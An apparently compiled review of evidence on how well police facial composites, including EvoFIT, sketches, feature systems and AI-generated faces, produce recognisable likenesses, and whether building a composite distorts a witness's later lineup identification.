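That figure is an odds ratio. After adjusting for differences between the studies, the researchers estimated naming rates of 56% for EvoFIT, 22% for sketches and 15% for feature systems. For EvoFIT against sketches, this gives

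$$\frac{0.56/0.44}{0.217/0.783} \approx 4.6$$

and the same calculation for feature systems gives 7.4. In plain percentages, people named EvoFIT composites about 2.6 times as often as sketches and 3.8 times as often as feature composites.

The adjusted 56% is also higher than any rate in the studies that followed police timing, in which witnesses waited a day or two. In those studies, people named 18–54% of EvoFIT composites, depending on the study and procedure, compared with 7–24% of sketches and 0–11% of composites from feature systems. EvoFIT's advantage is therefore large even without the adjustment, but most people who knew the face still did not recognise a typical EvoFIT composite.

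Most of the evidence for this advantage comes from comparisons between studies with different witnesses, operators and faces. Only one of the 23 studies tested EvoFIT and a feature system side by side. Its targets were snooker players, the delay was two days, and people named 21.6% of the EvoFIT composites and 4.1% of the others. The meta-analysis also left out EvoFIT prototypes from before about 2006, including the one that scored 1.5%. Leaving them out makes sense for judging the system police now use, but the pooled result then covers EvoFIT only after its developers had found out what worked.

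All 23 studies came from four British universities, and Charlie Frowd, one of EvoFIT's developers, took part in most of them. Other groups testing other systems have reported weaker results. Davies and colleagues found in 2000 that when witnesses worked from memory, people named 17% of E-FIT composites and 17% of those made with the much cruder Photofit. The E-FIT rate rose to 49% when witnesses could look at a photograph of the face while they worked. This suggests that the software could produce a recognisable face and that much of the problem lay in what witnesses could remember or convey.

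Valentine and colleagues tested the holistic system EFIT-V in 2010, and people named about a fifth of the composites made after a short delay. Feature composites made under similar conditions were named slightly more often, so letting witnesses choose whole faces isn't enough to produce EvoFIT's results. Frowd's team suggest that EFIT-V may do worse because it leaves the hair visible while the witness chooses.

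Police trials are closer to real use, but they lack ground truth. Lancashire police found that 20% of EvoFIT composites led directly to the identification of a suspect. In a later trial in Humberside, 60% of composites from an improved version did so, and 29% of those identifications resulted in convictions. Frowd and colleagues estimate from the field trials that EvoFIT has led to 5,000 identifications and 1,500 convictions in over 8,500 investigations. Multiplying 8,500 by Humberside's two rates gives almost exactly these totals, so they appear to be extrapolated from the most successful trial and not a count of cases.

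### Delay and the interview

In *The impact of forensic delay*, Portch, Brown and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly feature composites get worse as the delay before making them grows. Forty students who didn't follow football each saw a photograph of an England-level player and made a PRO-fit composite immediately, after three to four hours, after two days or after a week. Forty people who did follow football then tried to name the composites. The last column of the table gives the share of the names offered that were correct, calculated from the paper's counts.

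| Delay | Correct name | Wrong name | Share of offered names that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 29.2% | 48% |
| 3–4 hours | 12.4% | 26.8% | 32% |
| 2 days | 9.0% | 34.0% | 21% |
| 1 week | 3.1% | 53.6% | 5% |

After a week, people still offered many names, but nearly all were wrong. The researchers suggest that these composites had become so generic that they resembled other players. A real police appeal would do worse, because everyone in this experiment knew the players, while most people who see an appeal have never met the robber. Suppose 10,000 people see the picture and ten of them know him. At the two-day rate, about one of the ten would name him. If 1% of the others called with somebody else's name, the police would also receive about 100 wrong ones.

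Other experiments give conflicting results about when most of the decline happens. *Contemporary composite techniques* (Frowd et al., 2005), a companion to the 2005 comparison, used a two-day delay. People named 0% and 1.5% of composites from the two British feature systems, compared with nearly 20% after a few hours in the other experiment. Naming of sketches dropped less, from about 10% to 7%. But *The value of whole-face procedures for the construction and naming* (Frowd, Portch and colleagues, 2024) found only a small, statistically insignificant difference between PRO-fits made after three to four hours and after two days. This experiment was larger, with 96 witnesses who watched soap opera clips and 48 viewers of the programme who tried to name the composites.

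In that experiment, people named the right character 12% of the time and a wrong one 54% of the time, so fewer than one in five of the names they offered were correct. Yet 74% of the composites were correctly named by at least one person. A police appeal may need only one person to recognise the face, which helps to explain how composites with poor naming rates can still produce leads. It is still difficult to pick out the right name from the wrong ones.

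A better interview can make up for some of the delay. Portch and colleagues asked some witnesses to write a description of the face on their own, three to four hours after seeing it. The next day every witness had an ordinary interview and built a composite. Some also had a *holistic* interview, in which they thought about the face for a minute and then judged traits such as honesty or intelligence from its appearance.

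Among 40 witnesses who used PRO-fit, writing an early description raised correct naming of the composites from 20% to 40% with the ordinary interview, and from 30% to 54% with the holistic one. Among 20 witnesses who worked with a sketch artist, it raised correct naming from 35% to 48%. In the EvoFIT experiment, with 30 witnesses, people correctly named 29% of composites after an ordinary interview, 46% after a holistic one, and 72% when witnesses had also written an early description. Wrong names fell to 3% in this last group, so about 95% of the names people offered were right.

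That remarkable result comes from only nine people, who each tried to name the same ten composites of soap characters. The witnesses were also unsupervised between sessions, and some may have reread or rehearsed their descriptions. Frowd co-wrote the paper, although it declares no conflict of interest. The holistic interview has already proved less dependable than the pooled results suggested. The 2015 analysis found that it multiplied the odds of a correct name by 2.5, but it had no significant overall effect in the 96-witness experiment. There, it helped only when witnesses built the composite on the same day and viewers looked at it from the side, which makes the face seem longer and thinner.

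### Which signs of accuracy does a real case offer?

A detective with a composite of a robber has no photograph to compare it with. She can ask the witness how good the likeness is, find out how long the robber was in view and when the witness made the composite, and look for other witnesses. Each check is useful only if it predicts accuracy in experiments where the real face is known.

Only the witness can compare the composite with a memory of the robber. In research with EFIT-V, 57 witnesses rated their own composites, and people who knew the "culprits" well rated the same composites. For the 26 adult witnesses, the two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.46, so the witnesses' ratings accounted for about a fifth of the variation in the other set. For the 31 children, the correlation was practically zero. An adult's opinion is therefore worth recording, but it can't reveal a mistake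 in the memory. For example, a witness who took the edge of a scarf for a moustache will think that a composite with a moustache is a good likeness.

Ratings from colleagues are harder to justify. A detective who has never seen the robber can judge only whether the composite looks like a plausible face, or like the description. Raters in experiments can compare the composite with a photograph, but even their scores are not very sensitive to differences in how often people name composites correctly. In Portch and colleagues' delay experiment, correct naming fell almost ninefold between the shortest and longest delays, while average rated likeness fell only from 4.5 to 3.5. With PRO-fit and no early description, the holistic interview raised naming from 20% to 30% but did not improve rated likeness.

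The delay before the witness made the composite, which is recorded in the case file, is probably the most useful of the signs. A feature composite made a week after the crime deserves little weight. Even one made promptly may be a poor likeness, since people in that experiment failed to name nearly three-quarters of the composites made with no delay.

There is little evidence from composites on whether length of exposure matters just as much, though it seems likely to. In a 1978 experiment, Photofits made after seeing a face for 15 seconds were no worse than those made after two and a half minutes. But Photofits made with the face in view were no better than those made from memory, which suggests that the kit was too crude to benefit from a good memory. The 2015 meta-analysis couldn't test exposure in newer systems, because nearly all the studies that used photographs had shown them for about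 a minute. The meta-analysis predicts that longer exposure would help, as it does when people try to recognise a face.

A distinctive face is a better sign that people will recognize the composite, at least with some systems. In the 2005 comparison, people named 15.7% of composites of distinctive men and 5.5% of the rest. In a real case, the detective would have to rely on the witness to say whether the robber's face was distinctive. A striking composite doesn't establish this, because the witness or the operator may have got the striking feature wrong.

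### Combining several witnesses' composites

If several people saw the robber, police could combine their composites. In *Four heads are better than one* (2002), Bruce, Ness and colleagues combined four composites by *morphing*, which meant lining up the features and blending the images in equal parts. They reasoned that if witnesses make different mistakes, blending should weaken the mistakes and keep what the witnesses got right.

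In the more realistic experiment, 16 people each watched a 30-second video of one of four women and then made a PRO-fit composite of her from memory. Raters with photographs of the women gave the four-way morphs an average of 5.4 out of 10, against 4.25 for the individual composites. The best individual composite of each woman averaged 5.5 and the worst 2.3. A morph that is about as good as the best composite would be useful, since nobody in a real case knows which witness made the best one.

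The naming results were less decisive. When 32 people who knew the women tried to identify them, they succeeded with 28% of morphs, 22% of the best individual composites and 16% of the worst. They did best, at 38%, when shown all four composites together, but the differences weren't statistically significant. Wrong answers were rare, but most were for one composite, which people mistook for a professor who wasn't among the four women. Two callers who give the police the same name may likewise have been misled by the same mistake in the picture.

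The researchers also asked 64 strangers to compare the composites with arrays of six faces. Half the arrays didn't include the right woman, and with those, people wrongly picked somebody 59% of the time using the morph, 81% using the best individual composite and 87% using all four together. Four different faces give a viewer more chances to find a resemblance. The morph led to fewer wrong picks but was still far from safe for judging whether a particular suspect was the person the witnesses saw. The study had support from a joint project with the company that supplied PRO-fit, although morphing would work with any system.

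Hasel and Wells, who had no part in that study, also found at Iowa State that morphing helps, provided that not too many composites are morphed. When Valentine and colleagues tested EFIT-V composites, people named 24% of individual composites, 32% of morphs that combined four attempts by one witness and 44% of morphs that combined composites from four witnesses. Morphing one witness's attempts can smooth out chance errors made while building a composite, but adding other witnesses' memories produced the larger gain.

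In a separate experiment, Bruce and colleagues asked each witness to rate her composite and gave higher-rated composites more weight in the blend. These weighted morphs were no better than equally weighted ones. The weighting was mild, since ratings of 4 and 6 only changed the mix from 50:50 to 40:60, but the result gives no reason to let the most confident witness's composite dominate.

Morphing averages faces, which makes the result look more typical and weakens distinctive features. If only one of four witnesses remembered a scar, an equal blend would show it at about a quarter of its strength. The faint mark would represent their disagreement better than a sharp scar would, but a viewer could easily mistake it for a shadow.

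None of these experiments measured whether composites that agree with one another are more accurate than those that don't. Agreement should be some evidence of accuracy if the witnesses worked separately, but they may all have seen the face in the same bad light, and the software gives them the same features to choose from. If their errors had a correlation of 0.3, four witnesses would provide about as much information as two whose errors were independent. The operator can be another source of shared error. Frowd and colleagues warned in 2005 that an operator who has already made one composite of a man may unknowingly steer the next witness towards a similar face. British police therefore normally use a different operator for each composite when they suspect that one man committed several crimes.

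## How closely AI-generated faces match faces that are known

Reported success rates are far higher in some tests of AI-generated faces than in tests of police composites. But in most of those AI tests, the model worked from a photograph of the target or from another model's description of that photograph. People have tried to rebuild a face from memory with a generative model in only a few small experiments.

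### How a diffusion model draws a face

Many image generators, including Stable Diffusion, are *diffusion models*. Developers train them by mixing random noise into a huge number of pictures and having the model estimate the noise. If z⁰ is a clean picture and ε is the noise, the mixture at step t is

$$z^t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z^0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

where ᾱ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the steps go on. A model that can estimate ε can rearrange this equation to estimate the clean picture. To draw the robber, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step, while the words of the statement steer every estimate.

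The nose therefore comes from the faces in the training data and the random noise the model started from. With different noise, the same words produce a different nose. A sketch can narrow the range of possible faces. An add-on called ControlNet feeds the sketch into the model at every step, so the lines fix where the features go, but the model still supplies the skin, the colours and anything else the sketch leaves out.

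Words in the prompt can also change features they don't mention. In *Revealing an Unattractivity Bias in Mental Reconstruction of Occluded Faces* (2024), researchers covered part of each of 100 faces and had Stable Diffusion fill in the same area several times. One prompt asked for "an attractive beautiful person" and another for "a hideous appalling person". Neither phrase describes the shape of any feature, so the model determined what made a face look hideous. If an officer types "rough-looking" into the robbery prompt, the model similarly determines what that looks like.

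The model can also lose details that the witness did give. The text encoder in *Gen-AI Police Sketches with Stable Diffusion* accepts only 77 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the researchers cut off the rest. Cavasin, Biasetton and colleagues (2025), in *TeLL-Me what you can't see*, found that prompts describing the eyes or nose produced close-ups of those features, and those describing the ears produced profiles. Mentioning facial hair also made the pictures less faithful, so they left it out of the prompts, which would be a poor solution when facial hair is the suspect's most memorable feature.

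### Removing a mask

Cooper and Farid tested whether commercial AI models can recover the hidden half of a face when the other half is visible, an easier task than drawing a face from words. They did so after an AI-"unmasked" picture led internet users to the wrong man.

Researchers took photographs of 400 people, half of them women, with 100 each from four racial groups, and cut away everything below the bridge of the nose. ChatGPT and Gemini completed all 400 faces. Grok completed 80, because the researchers had to use its website by hand. In a second test, ChatGPT and Gemini removed real COVID masks from photographs of 91 US senators, and the researchers compared the results with the senators' official portraits.

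Each result was scored with ArcFace, a face-recognition network that turns a face into a list of 512 numbers. The score is the cosine of the angle between two faces' lists, and runs from −1 to 1. Pairs of real photographs were also scored, to find out what a given score means.

| Faces compared | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Two photographs of the same person | 0.71 | 0.07 |
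| Celebrity lookalikes (63 pairs) | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Different people of the same gender and race | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Original and ChatGPT's version, lower half cut away | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Original and Grok's version, lower half cut away | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| Original and Gemini's version, lower half cut away | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| Senator's portrait and ChatGPT's version, real mask | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| Senator's portrait and Gemini's version, real mask | 0.38 | 0.09 |

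The completed faces were much closer to the originals than a lookalike would be, but clearly less close than a second photograph of the same person. The models were given the real eyes and forehead from the same photograph used for the comparison, so it is hard to say how much of the resemblance came from the part they generated. Cooper and Farid don't report how a face with the right upper half and a stranger's lower half would score. Without that figure, nobody can tell whether the generated jaws matched any better than a stranger's would.

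The comparison with 0.71 also favors the models. That average comes from pairs of photographs taken in different places, with different lighting and poses, whereas a completed face had the same lighting and pose as its original. The senators are a more realistic test in this respect. By Cooper and Farid's own averages, only Gemini did worse on them, although they write that both models did. ChatGPT rose from 0.34 to 0.41. A fitted mask shows some of the jaw's shape, which may have helped. ChatGPT's training data may also have included pictures of the senators, an advantage it wouldn't have with an unknown robber.

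Both models scored slightly lower on women, and both showed some differences between racial groups. One model's score on a particular senator did little to predict the other's, since the two sets of scores shared only 18% of their variation.

Cooper and Farid conclude that AI-unmasked faces are unsuitable for identifying people. That seems right, although they measured resemblance, not how often a search with such a face would return the wrong person. The robbery witness's case is even harder because the model would have no part of the robber's face to start from.

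### A hundred versions of one face

The researchers also had ChatGPT unmask one senator 100 times. The scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.54 and averaged 0.42. A single picture could have scored anywhere in that range.

A reviewer in the robbery case couldn't calculate these scores, because each one compares a picture with the real face. She could, however, generate 100 pictures of the robber and compare them with one another. Let p be the average ArcFace score between pairs of these pictures, and s the average score they would get against a photograph of the robber. For a large set of pictures,

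$$s \le \sqrt{p}$$

This is because ArcFace represents each face as an arrow of length 1. The average of all the generated arrows has a length of about √p, and s can't exceed that length, whichever way the robber's arrow points. If the pictures score 0.16 against each other, their average score against the robber is at most about 0.4. A reviewer who sees that much disagreement between the pictures knows that most of them are poor likenesses.

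She can't conclude from close agreement that the pictures resemble the right man. If they score 0.81 against each other, s could be as high as 0.9, but it could also be zero, because they may all resemble the same wrong man. When Cooper and Farid repeated the test with Gemini, its scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.36 and averaged 0.28. ChatGPT's scores varied more, but their average was higher than Gemini's best score.

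A set of pictures can look alike for reasons unrelated to the robber. If the software always starts from the same noise, it will return the same face every time. Models may also favour typical faces. Dolan (2026), in *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces*, reports a study that found generated faces tend to be "hyper-average". A hundred pictures of average-looking men would look quite alike even if the robber did not look average.

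### Benchmarks for suspect faces

The highest success rates come from *IdentiFace*, which combines a written description, a simple sketch and a very blurred image like one a distant security camera might record. The researchers tested it on photographs of celebrities and on a second set from Flickr. They had face-recognition software search a database for the face most similar to the generated one, and counted a success when it returned the right person. The table gives the results for single attempts, using the recognition network AdaFace.

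| What the model received | Celebrities | Flickr faces |
|---|---|---|
| Description | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Description and blurred image | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| Description and sketch | 53% | 44% |
| All three | 66% | 59% |

The first row is closest to the robbery, and its 0.6% is 11 of about 1,820 celebrity faces. That model was at a disadvantage because it was the only one the researchers hadn't trained on their own collection of faces. But the trained model in the second row, which was also given a blurred image, did barely better.

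Nearly all the success depended on the sketch, which software had made from the photograph of the target. The researchers shrank the same photograph to 8 × 8 pixels to make the blurred image, and a vision-language model wrote the description from that photograph, so no witness contributed to any of the three.

The system can also refine a face in rounds, which raised the success rate from 66% to 84% for celebrities. The researchers simulated the witness with a program that generally kept an edit if it brought the picture closer to the real face and otherwise undid it. A real witness can't measure that closeness. Picking one face out of 18,000 takes about 14 bits of information, and six correct decisions to keep or undo an edit can supply up to six bits. The program judged closeness with AdaFace, which the researchers had also used in training. When the search used a different network, SFace,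 the same rounds of editing added 7 percentage points instead of 17.

A smaller test used eight volunteers instead of the program, but they could see the target's photograph as they worked. They succeeded in 20 of 24 attempts. All four failures involved the same two targets. For each, the search kept returning the same wrong person, which a detective might have mistaken for confirmation.

Every target was in the database, so these tests resemble lineups that always contain the culprit. A search for the most similar face always returns somebody, whether or not the right person is there. The researchers treated two faces as the same person if their similarity was at least about 0.385. After all the rounds of editing, the generated celebrity faces had an average similarity of 0.33 to their targets. They were usually closer to the right person than to anyone else in the database, but the typical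 one wouldn't have counted as a match under that threshold.

*Gen-AI Police Sketches* provides much weaker evidence. ChatGPT-4 wrote its 295 descriptions, and the models started from a finished sketch of the face, with a setting that let them change it only slightly. The best of the three models, the only one that didn't use CLIP to match the description, scored 0.72 for structural similarity, where 1 means identical images. The other two scored about 0.60. The paper uses the score to measure both accuracy and how little the picture changed between rounds. A model that returned the sketch untouched would do very well on how little the picture changed.

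Cavasin and colleagues generated new pictures of wanted and missing people from photographs of them. This is a different task from drawing a stranger, but the results show how a likeness can be lost. Two vision-language models described each person's age, build, colouring and other basic characteristics with 82% to 86% accuracy, including partial credit for near misses such as brown hair instead of black. So even descriptions written with the photograph in view contained mistakes. Pictures generated partly from earlier generated pictures resembled the person less. The system also often gave people from ethnic minorities lighter skin than they had.

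*CG-GAN* (Zaltron, Zurlo and Risi, 2019) reports an older experiment in which 13 people built composites of target faces by breeding and editing generated faces. They could look at the target throughout, because the researchers wanted to test the software without failures of memory affecting the result. The targets came from the same face generator, so the software was certainly able to draw them.

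Working from a photograph is a reasonable way to test the software, but it overstates how well the software would work for the police. A description based on a photograph has none of the gaps or mistakes of a witness's memory, and the builder gets accurate feedback after every change. With E-FIT, people named composites almost three times as often when the builder could see the photograph. Nobody has measured this difference for a diffusion model, but it could be larger, because a photorealistic model adds more detail that a witness would have to check.

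### What the scores measure

Vice reported that the developers of an early AI police-sketch tool admitted there was no metric for the accuracy of its pictures. Researchers now use several metrics, which measure quite different things.

| Measure | What it compares | Kind of fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Text-image match | Picture and description | To the statement |
| Pixel similarity | Picture and a reference image | To the event, if the reference shows the real face |
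| Face-recognition score | Picture and a photograph of the real face | To the event, as far as the network can judge identity |
| Naming by people | Picture and the faces that viewers know | To the event, for the features people use to recognise someone |

In the robbery case, a reviewer could calculate only the text-image score, which measures how well a picture matches the description. *IdentiFace* shows that choosing a model by this score can mean choosing one that is much worse at finding the right person. On the celebrity photographs, the model that received only the description had the best text-image score, 4.6, but found the right person 0.6% of the time. The model that received all three inputs scored 0.9 and found the right person 66% of the time.

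By contrast, a pixel similarity score falls when the lighting or head angle changes, even if the face is exactly right, and it can be high for a picture with the right hair and background but the wrong nose.

Face-recognition scores are better suited to the purpose, but each network has its own scale. The best *IdentiFace* model's single-attempt pictures of celebrities had an average similarity to their targets of 0.31 on AdaFace and 0.58 on SFace, and neither number should be compared with Cooper and Farid's 0.71. Networks can also rate the same pictures very differently. When the *IdentiFace* researchers overlaid the sketch on the blurred image without generating a face, AdaFace found the right celebrity 14% of the time and SFace 1.6%.

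None of these studies asked people who knew the target to name the picture, so their results can't be compared with EvoFIT's naming rates. The 84% figure doesn't show better performance than the 56% figure.

### Rebuilding a face from memory

A few experiments have tested a generative model with people working from memory. In the most recent, *HAIFAI* (2024), Strohm, Bâce and Bulling asked 12 colleagues and friends to memorise a photograph of a face, with no time limit, and then took the photograph away.

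The participants judged whole faces, as in EvoFIT, and didn't have to describe anything. In each of up to 20 rounds, they ranked six faces by resemblance to the one they remembered. A network then combined the rankings and predicted the settings that would make StyleGAN2, an older type of face generator, produce the remembered face. Finally, the participants could use 24 sliders to adjust features such as the width of the nose. The whole process took about 11 minutes.

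Another 18 people compared the results with lineups of four photographs, which showed the target and the three most similar faces in two large collections. They picked the target 60.6% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. The rate was 56.1% for composites that people had made with CG-GAN. The sliders made almost no difference, since the rate was 59.3% for faces made by ranking alone.

This is the best evidence that someone can get a useful likeness from a generative model without looking at the target, but the study was small and the conditions were easy. Participants began as soon as they had memorised the face, while a police witness may wait days, and the target was in every lineup, as Strohm and colleagues point out. Their system also scored higher than CG-GAN on automatic similarity, 0.43 against 0.36, but they had trained it to do well on that score.

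Ranking faces also introduces error. The researchers collected rankings from 275 people online to build the system, and for 15 of the target faces they had rankings from two people. These had a correlation of 0.27, which means the two people agreed about 63% of the time on which of two faces looked more like the target, compared with 50% by chance. The rankings that the network used to find the face were about this noisy.

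An earlier system from the same group, *Usable and Fast Interactive Mental Face Reconstruction* (2023), also relied on ranking. Police forces are starting to use text-to-image models to draw faces that witnesses describe from memory, but no published experiment seems to have tested this method. The test wouldn't be hard to run. Researchers could use the design of the 2005 composite comparison, replace E-FIT with an image model, and ask people who know the targets to name the pictures.

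## Whether making or seeing a composite changes a witness's memory

A witness who helps make a composite of the robber, or another who only sees it on the news, may later have to pick him out of a lineup. On average, building a composite seems to do little harm, though the evidence is weaker than it first appears. Seeing somebody else's inaccurate composite can lead a witness to pick an innocent person whose face matches its errors.

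### How a composite could affect a later choice

A composite that looks little like the robber gives the witness misleading information about his face, which may compete with her memory of it, blend into it or replace it. She can also pick the wrong face through a failure of source monitoring, in which she recognizes a face but misremembers where she saw it. *Composite communication* (Vredeveldt and Tredoux, 2022) describes a ticket agent who identified a sailor as the man who had robbed him. The sailor looked familiar because he had bought tickets from the agent several times before the robbery.

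Building a composite could damage a witness's memory more than seeing one. A witness to a robbery who spends half an hour choosing noses and eyebrows has to take apart a face that she remembers as a whole. But she also has to keep recalling the robber's face, which could strengthen her memory of it. She also knows that the composite is her own work. If it looks obviously artificial, she is unlikely to mistake it for the robber, because people tend to resist misinformation when they notice that it conflicts with what they remember. A photorealistic rendering might remove that protection.

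A composite can also shift a witness's response criterion, even if she hasn't seen a poor one. She may realize how little she remembers when she struggles to produce a likeness, and she may become more willing to choose someone if another witness's composite looks right to her.

### The 2005 experiments

Much of the concern about building composites goes back to *Building face composites can harm lineup identification performance* (Wells, Charman and Olson, 2005), which tested 150 people with 50 different faces. Each person looked at a photograph for three minutes while rating the face on ten traits, such as intelligence, and then wrote a description of it. A third of them then built a composite with FACES, a feature system, another third each looked at one of those composites, and the rest did neither. Two days later, everyone saw six photographs, one of which showed the right person, and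 could choose nobody. The last column of the table is calculated from the others.

| Group | Picked the right person | Picked a wrong person | Picked nobody | Share of picks that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No composite | 84% | 6% | 10% | 93% |
| Saw a composite | 44% | 6% | 50% | 88% |
| Built a composite | 10% | 30% | 58% | 25% |

Half of the people who had seen a composite picked nobody, but those who did pick somebody were right almost as often as the controls, so they seem to have been more cautious. People who had built a composite also tended to pick nobody, but when they did pick somebody they were wrong three times out of four, which caution can't explain.

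The researchers then pressed people who had picked nobody to choose a face anyway. In *'It's the Thought that Counts'*, an attempted replication from 2009, Kempen reports that accuracy was then 82% for people who had seen a composite and 30% for those who had built one, where guessing would give 17%. Evidently most of those who had seen a composite could still recognise the face, while most of those who had built one could not.

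A second experiment, with 200 people and a video of a simulated crime, included some lineups without the culprit. When the culprit was in the lineup, 18% of those who had built a composite and 60% of controls picked him. When he was absent, 26% of builders and 20% of controls picked someone. Wells and colleagues found that building a composite sharply reduced correct picks but did not significantly increase mistaken picks from lineups without the culprit.

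### Weaker memory or greater caution?

*Signal detection theory* offers a way to tell these apart. It assumes that a witness has some sense of how well each face matches her memory, and picks one only if the match is strong enough. How strong it has to be is her response criterion. Her ability to tell the culprit from other people is called *discriminability*, or d′. Researchers estimate it from the hit rate H, the share of witnesses who pick the culprit when he is there, and the false-alarm rate F, the share who pick somebody when he isn't:

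$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A weaker memory lowers d′. A more cautious witness is less likely to pick someone from either kind of lineup, which lowers both H and F and leaves d′ the same.

Dumbell (2008), in *Face composite production effects on witness memory*, uses an imaginary police force that shines spotlights on its lineups to show why measures simpler than d′ can mislead. With the spotlights, correct identifications fall from 50% to 30% and mistaken ones from 20% to 10%. The lights seem to make witnesses less accurate if you subtract the mistaken rate from the correct rate, but more accurate if you divide the correct rate by the mistaken rate. By the formula above, d′ falls only slightly, from 0.84 to 0.76, so the lights mainly make witnesses more cautious.

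The same calculation can be applied to the second experiment by Wells and colleagues. The two middle rows of this table are hypothetical.

| Witnesses | Picked the culprit when he was there | Picked somebody when he wasn't | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 60% | 20% | 1.1 |
| Same memory, more caution | 40% | 9% | 1.1 |
| Weaker memory, same rate of false picks | 40% | 20% | 0.6 |
| Builders | 18% | 26% | −0.3 |

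An experiment that used only lineups containing the culprit would not distinguish the two middle rows, because correct picks fall from 60% to 40% in both. Correct picks outnumber false ones by three to one among the controls, by more than four to one among the cautious witnesses, and by two to one among those with weaker memories. A detective therefore has more reason to trust a pick from a cautious witness than one from a control, and less reason to trust a pick from a witness with a weaker memory.

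The builders' memory appears to have been damaged, because they picked the culprit far less often but were no more reluctant to choose someone when he was absent. Their d′ can fall below zero because a hit means picking the culprit, while a false alarm means picking anyone when he is absent. The formula assumes that memory strength follows normal curves. Dumbell doubts that human recognition fits them so neatly, but a gap this wide doesn't depend on that assumption.

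Where building a composite leads to a smaller drop in correct picks, the reason may be that witnesses become more cautious about picking anyone. In a later, unpublished experiment by Kempen, dated 2012, 69% of people who had built a composite picked the right person, against 83% of controls. But when that person wasn't in the lineup, only 3% of builders picked someone, against 11% of controls. These rates give a d′, a measure of how well people tell the right person from others, of 2.4 for builders and 2.2 for controls, so the fall in correct picks needn't mean that builders' memories were worse. However, only a handful of people made the false picks.

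Evidence that building a composite helps has the same weakness. In 2001, Meissner and Brigham pooled a small set of studies and found that people who had built a composite were 1.56 times more likely than controls to identify the right person. As Dumbell points out, they analysed only hit rates. In the two experiments with the clearest benefit, almost nobody in either group made a false pick, so building a composite may simply have made people more willing to choose someone.

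### What later experiments and the pooled result show

Nobody has reproduced the full size of the 2005 effect. Maskow and colleagues copied the three-minute exposure, and 98% of builders picked the right person, compared with 100% of controls, but the test was so easy that it could hardly have revealed any harm. When they cut the exposure to 16 seconds, 77% of builders and 80% of controls were right in one comparison, and 83% and 93% in another. When Dumbell showed the face for two or three seconds, 46% of builders and 64% of controls were right, but the study had too few people for the difference to be statistically significant. In Kempen's 2009 replication, with a five-second exposure, the figures were 44% and 65%, a difference that was significant until Kempen corrected for lineups in which some faces stood out.

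*Does constructing a facial composite affect eyewitness memory?* (Tredoux, Sporer and colleagues, 2021) pooled 23 studies with 2,276 participants. The two experiments by Wells and colleagues differed so much from the rest that the reviewers calculated some results with and without them. The table shows odds ratios, with 95% confidence intervals, comparing participants who built a composite with controls. A ratio below 1 means that those who built a composite made that choice less often.

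| Choice | All studies | Without the 2005 experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the right person | 0.67 (0.41–1.11) | 1.01 (0.73–1.40) |
| Picked a wrong person when the right one was there | 0.96 (0.62–1.49) | 0.71 (0.51–1.00) |
| Picked anybody when the right person was absent | 0.93 (0.68–1.28) | not recalculated |

Suppose that two-thirds of witnesses would pick out the robber if they had never built a composite. Without the 2005 experiments, the average rate for witnesses who built one could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 74%. With them, it could be anywhere from 45% to 69%. The effect is not statistically significant in either case, and neither interval allows a typical fall from 84% to 10%, but the wider one leaves room for serious harm.

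Leaving out the 2005 results is reasonable when estimating what usually happens, since eight statistical checks marked them as outliers and a close replication failed to reproduce them. But Tredoux and colleagues could not explain the 2005 results. They suggest that the lineups reused the photograph people had studied, which would have made the task easy for controls, whereas Dumbell writes that the lineups used a different photograph. They also mention the three-minute exposure, but a longer look ought to make a memory harder to damage. A 2016 experiment by Topp-Manriquez and colleagues, which is not in the pool, also pointed towards harm, and its participants used FACES too.

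The effect may depend on the software, or on something that varies with it. Leaving aside the 2005 experiments, seven of the pooled comparisons used FACES, one of them together with a second system. Builders did worse than controls in all seven, with 71% against 82% correct when weighted by study size. Six others used the British systems E-FIT or EFIT-V, and builders did better in five of them, with 57% against 44% correct. An average near zero can therefore result from a loss in one group of studies and a gain in the other.

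The reviewers did not look for such differences, because their test for variation between studies was not significant once they had removed the outliers. Anyone who divides up 23 studies after seeing the results will find some pattern, so this one is only tentative. FACES and E-FIT both build faces from separate features, which counts against the idea that breaking a face into features harms memory. The studies also came from different laboratories and used different delays. In the experiment with the largest gain, by Davis and colleagues in 2014, people saw the lineup soon after building the composite. The share who picked the right person rose from 45% to 67%, and false picks from lineups without that person fell slightly, from 62% to 57%. Greater readiness to choose would have raised both, so building the composite probably refreshed their memories. An older study found that this kind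 of benefit faded as the delay before the lineup grew.

Delay is a problem across the pooled studies. In the typical study, people began the composite about eight minutes after seeing the face, while police witnesses usually wait at least a day or two. Many participants were students who used the software alone, with little training. They also had not been victims of a crime, whereas police officers have described witnesses who cried uncontrollably while trying to build a composite.

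*Advances in Facial Composite Technology, Utilizing Holistic Construction* (2019) reports an experiment with more realistic timing. 245 people watched a video of somebody stealing a phone from an office. Two days later, all wrote a description, then 84 built a composite with E-FIT, 80 built one with EFIT-V and 81 went home. An average of 20 days after that, they looked at lineups of nine. In every group, between 57.5% and 72.5% made the right decision, and the small differences between groups favoured those who had built a composite.

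The researchers also tested whether the groups were similar enough to treat any difference as negligible. They used Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, and set the limit at 0.3. That limit is generous, because between two equal groups 0.3 could mean 65% correct against 35%. The confidence intervals stayed below it, with upper ends of 0.13 for lineups with the culprit and 0.20 for those without. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large effect at these delays, but it does not rule out a modest one.

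It also tested two opposing predictions about holistic systems such as EFIT-V. EFIT-V should harm memory less than E-FIT if the harm comes from taking a face apart, but more if realistic images interfere more, since its pictures look much more like photographs. People who knew the culprits rated the EFIT-V composites as better likenesses (5.0 out of 10, against 4.1 for E-FIT), yet the EFIT-V and E-FIT groups did about equally well at the lineup. This is mildly reassuring about realistic pictures, although image models can produce even more realistic faces.

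Likeness ratings did not predict who would choose correctly either. In a 1994 experiment by Holland and colleagues, people who had built better composites recognised more faces, 84% compared with 68%. But a witness with a good memory tends to do well at both tasks, so this doesn't show that a good composite improves memory.

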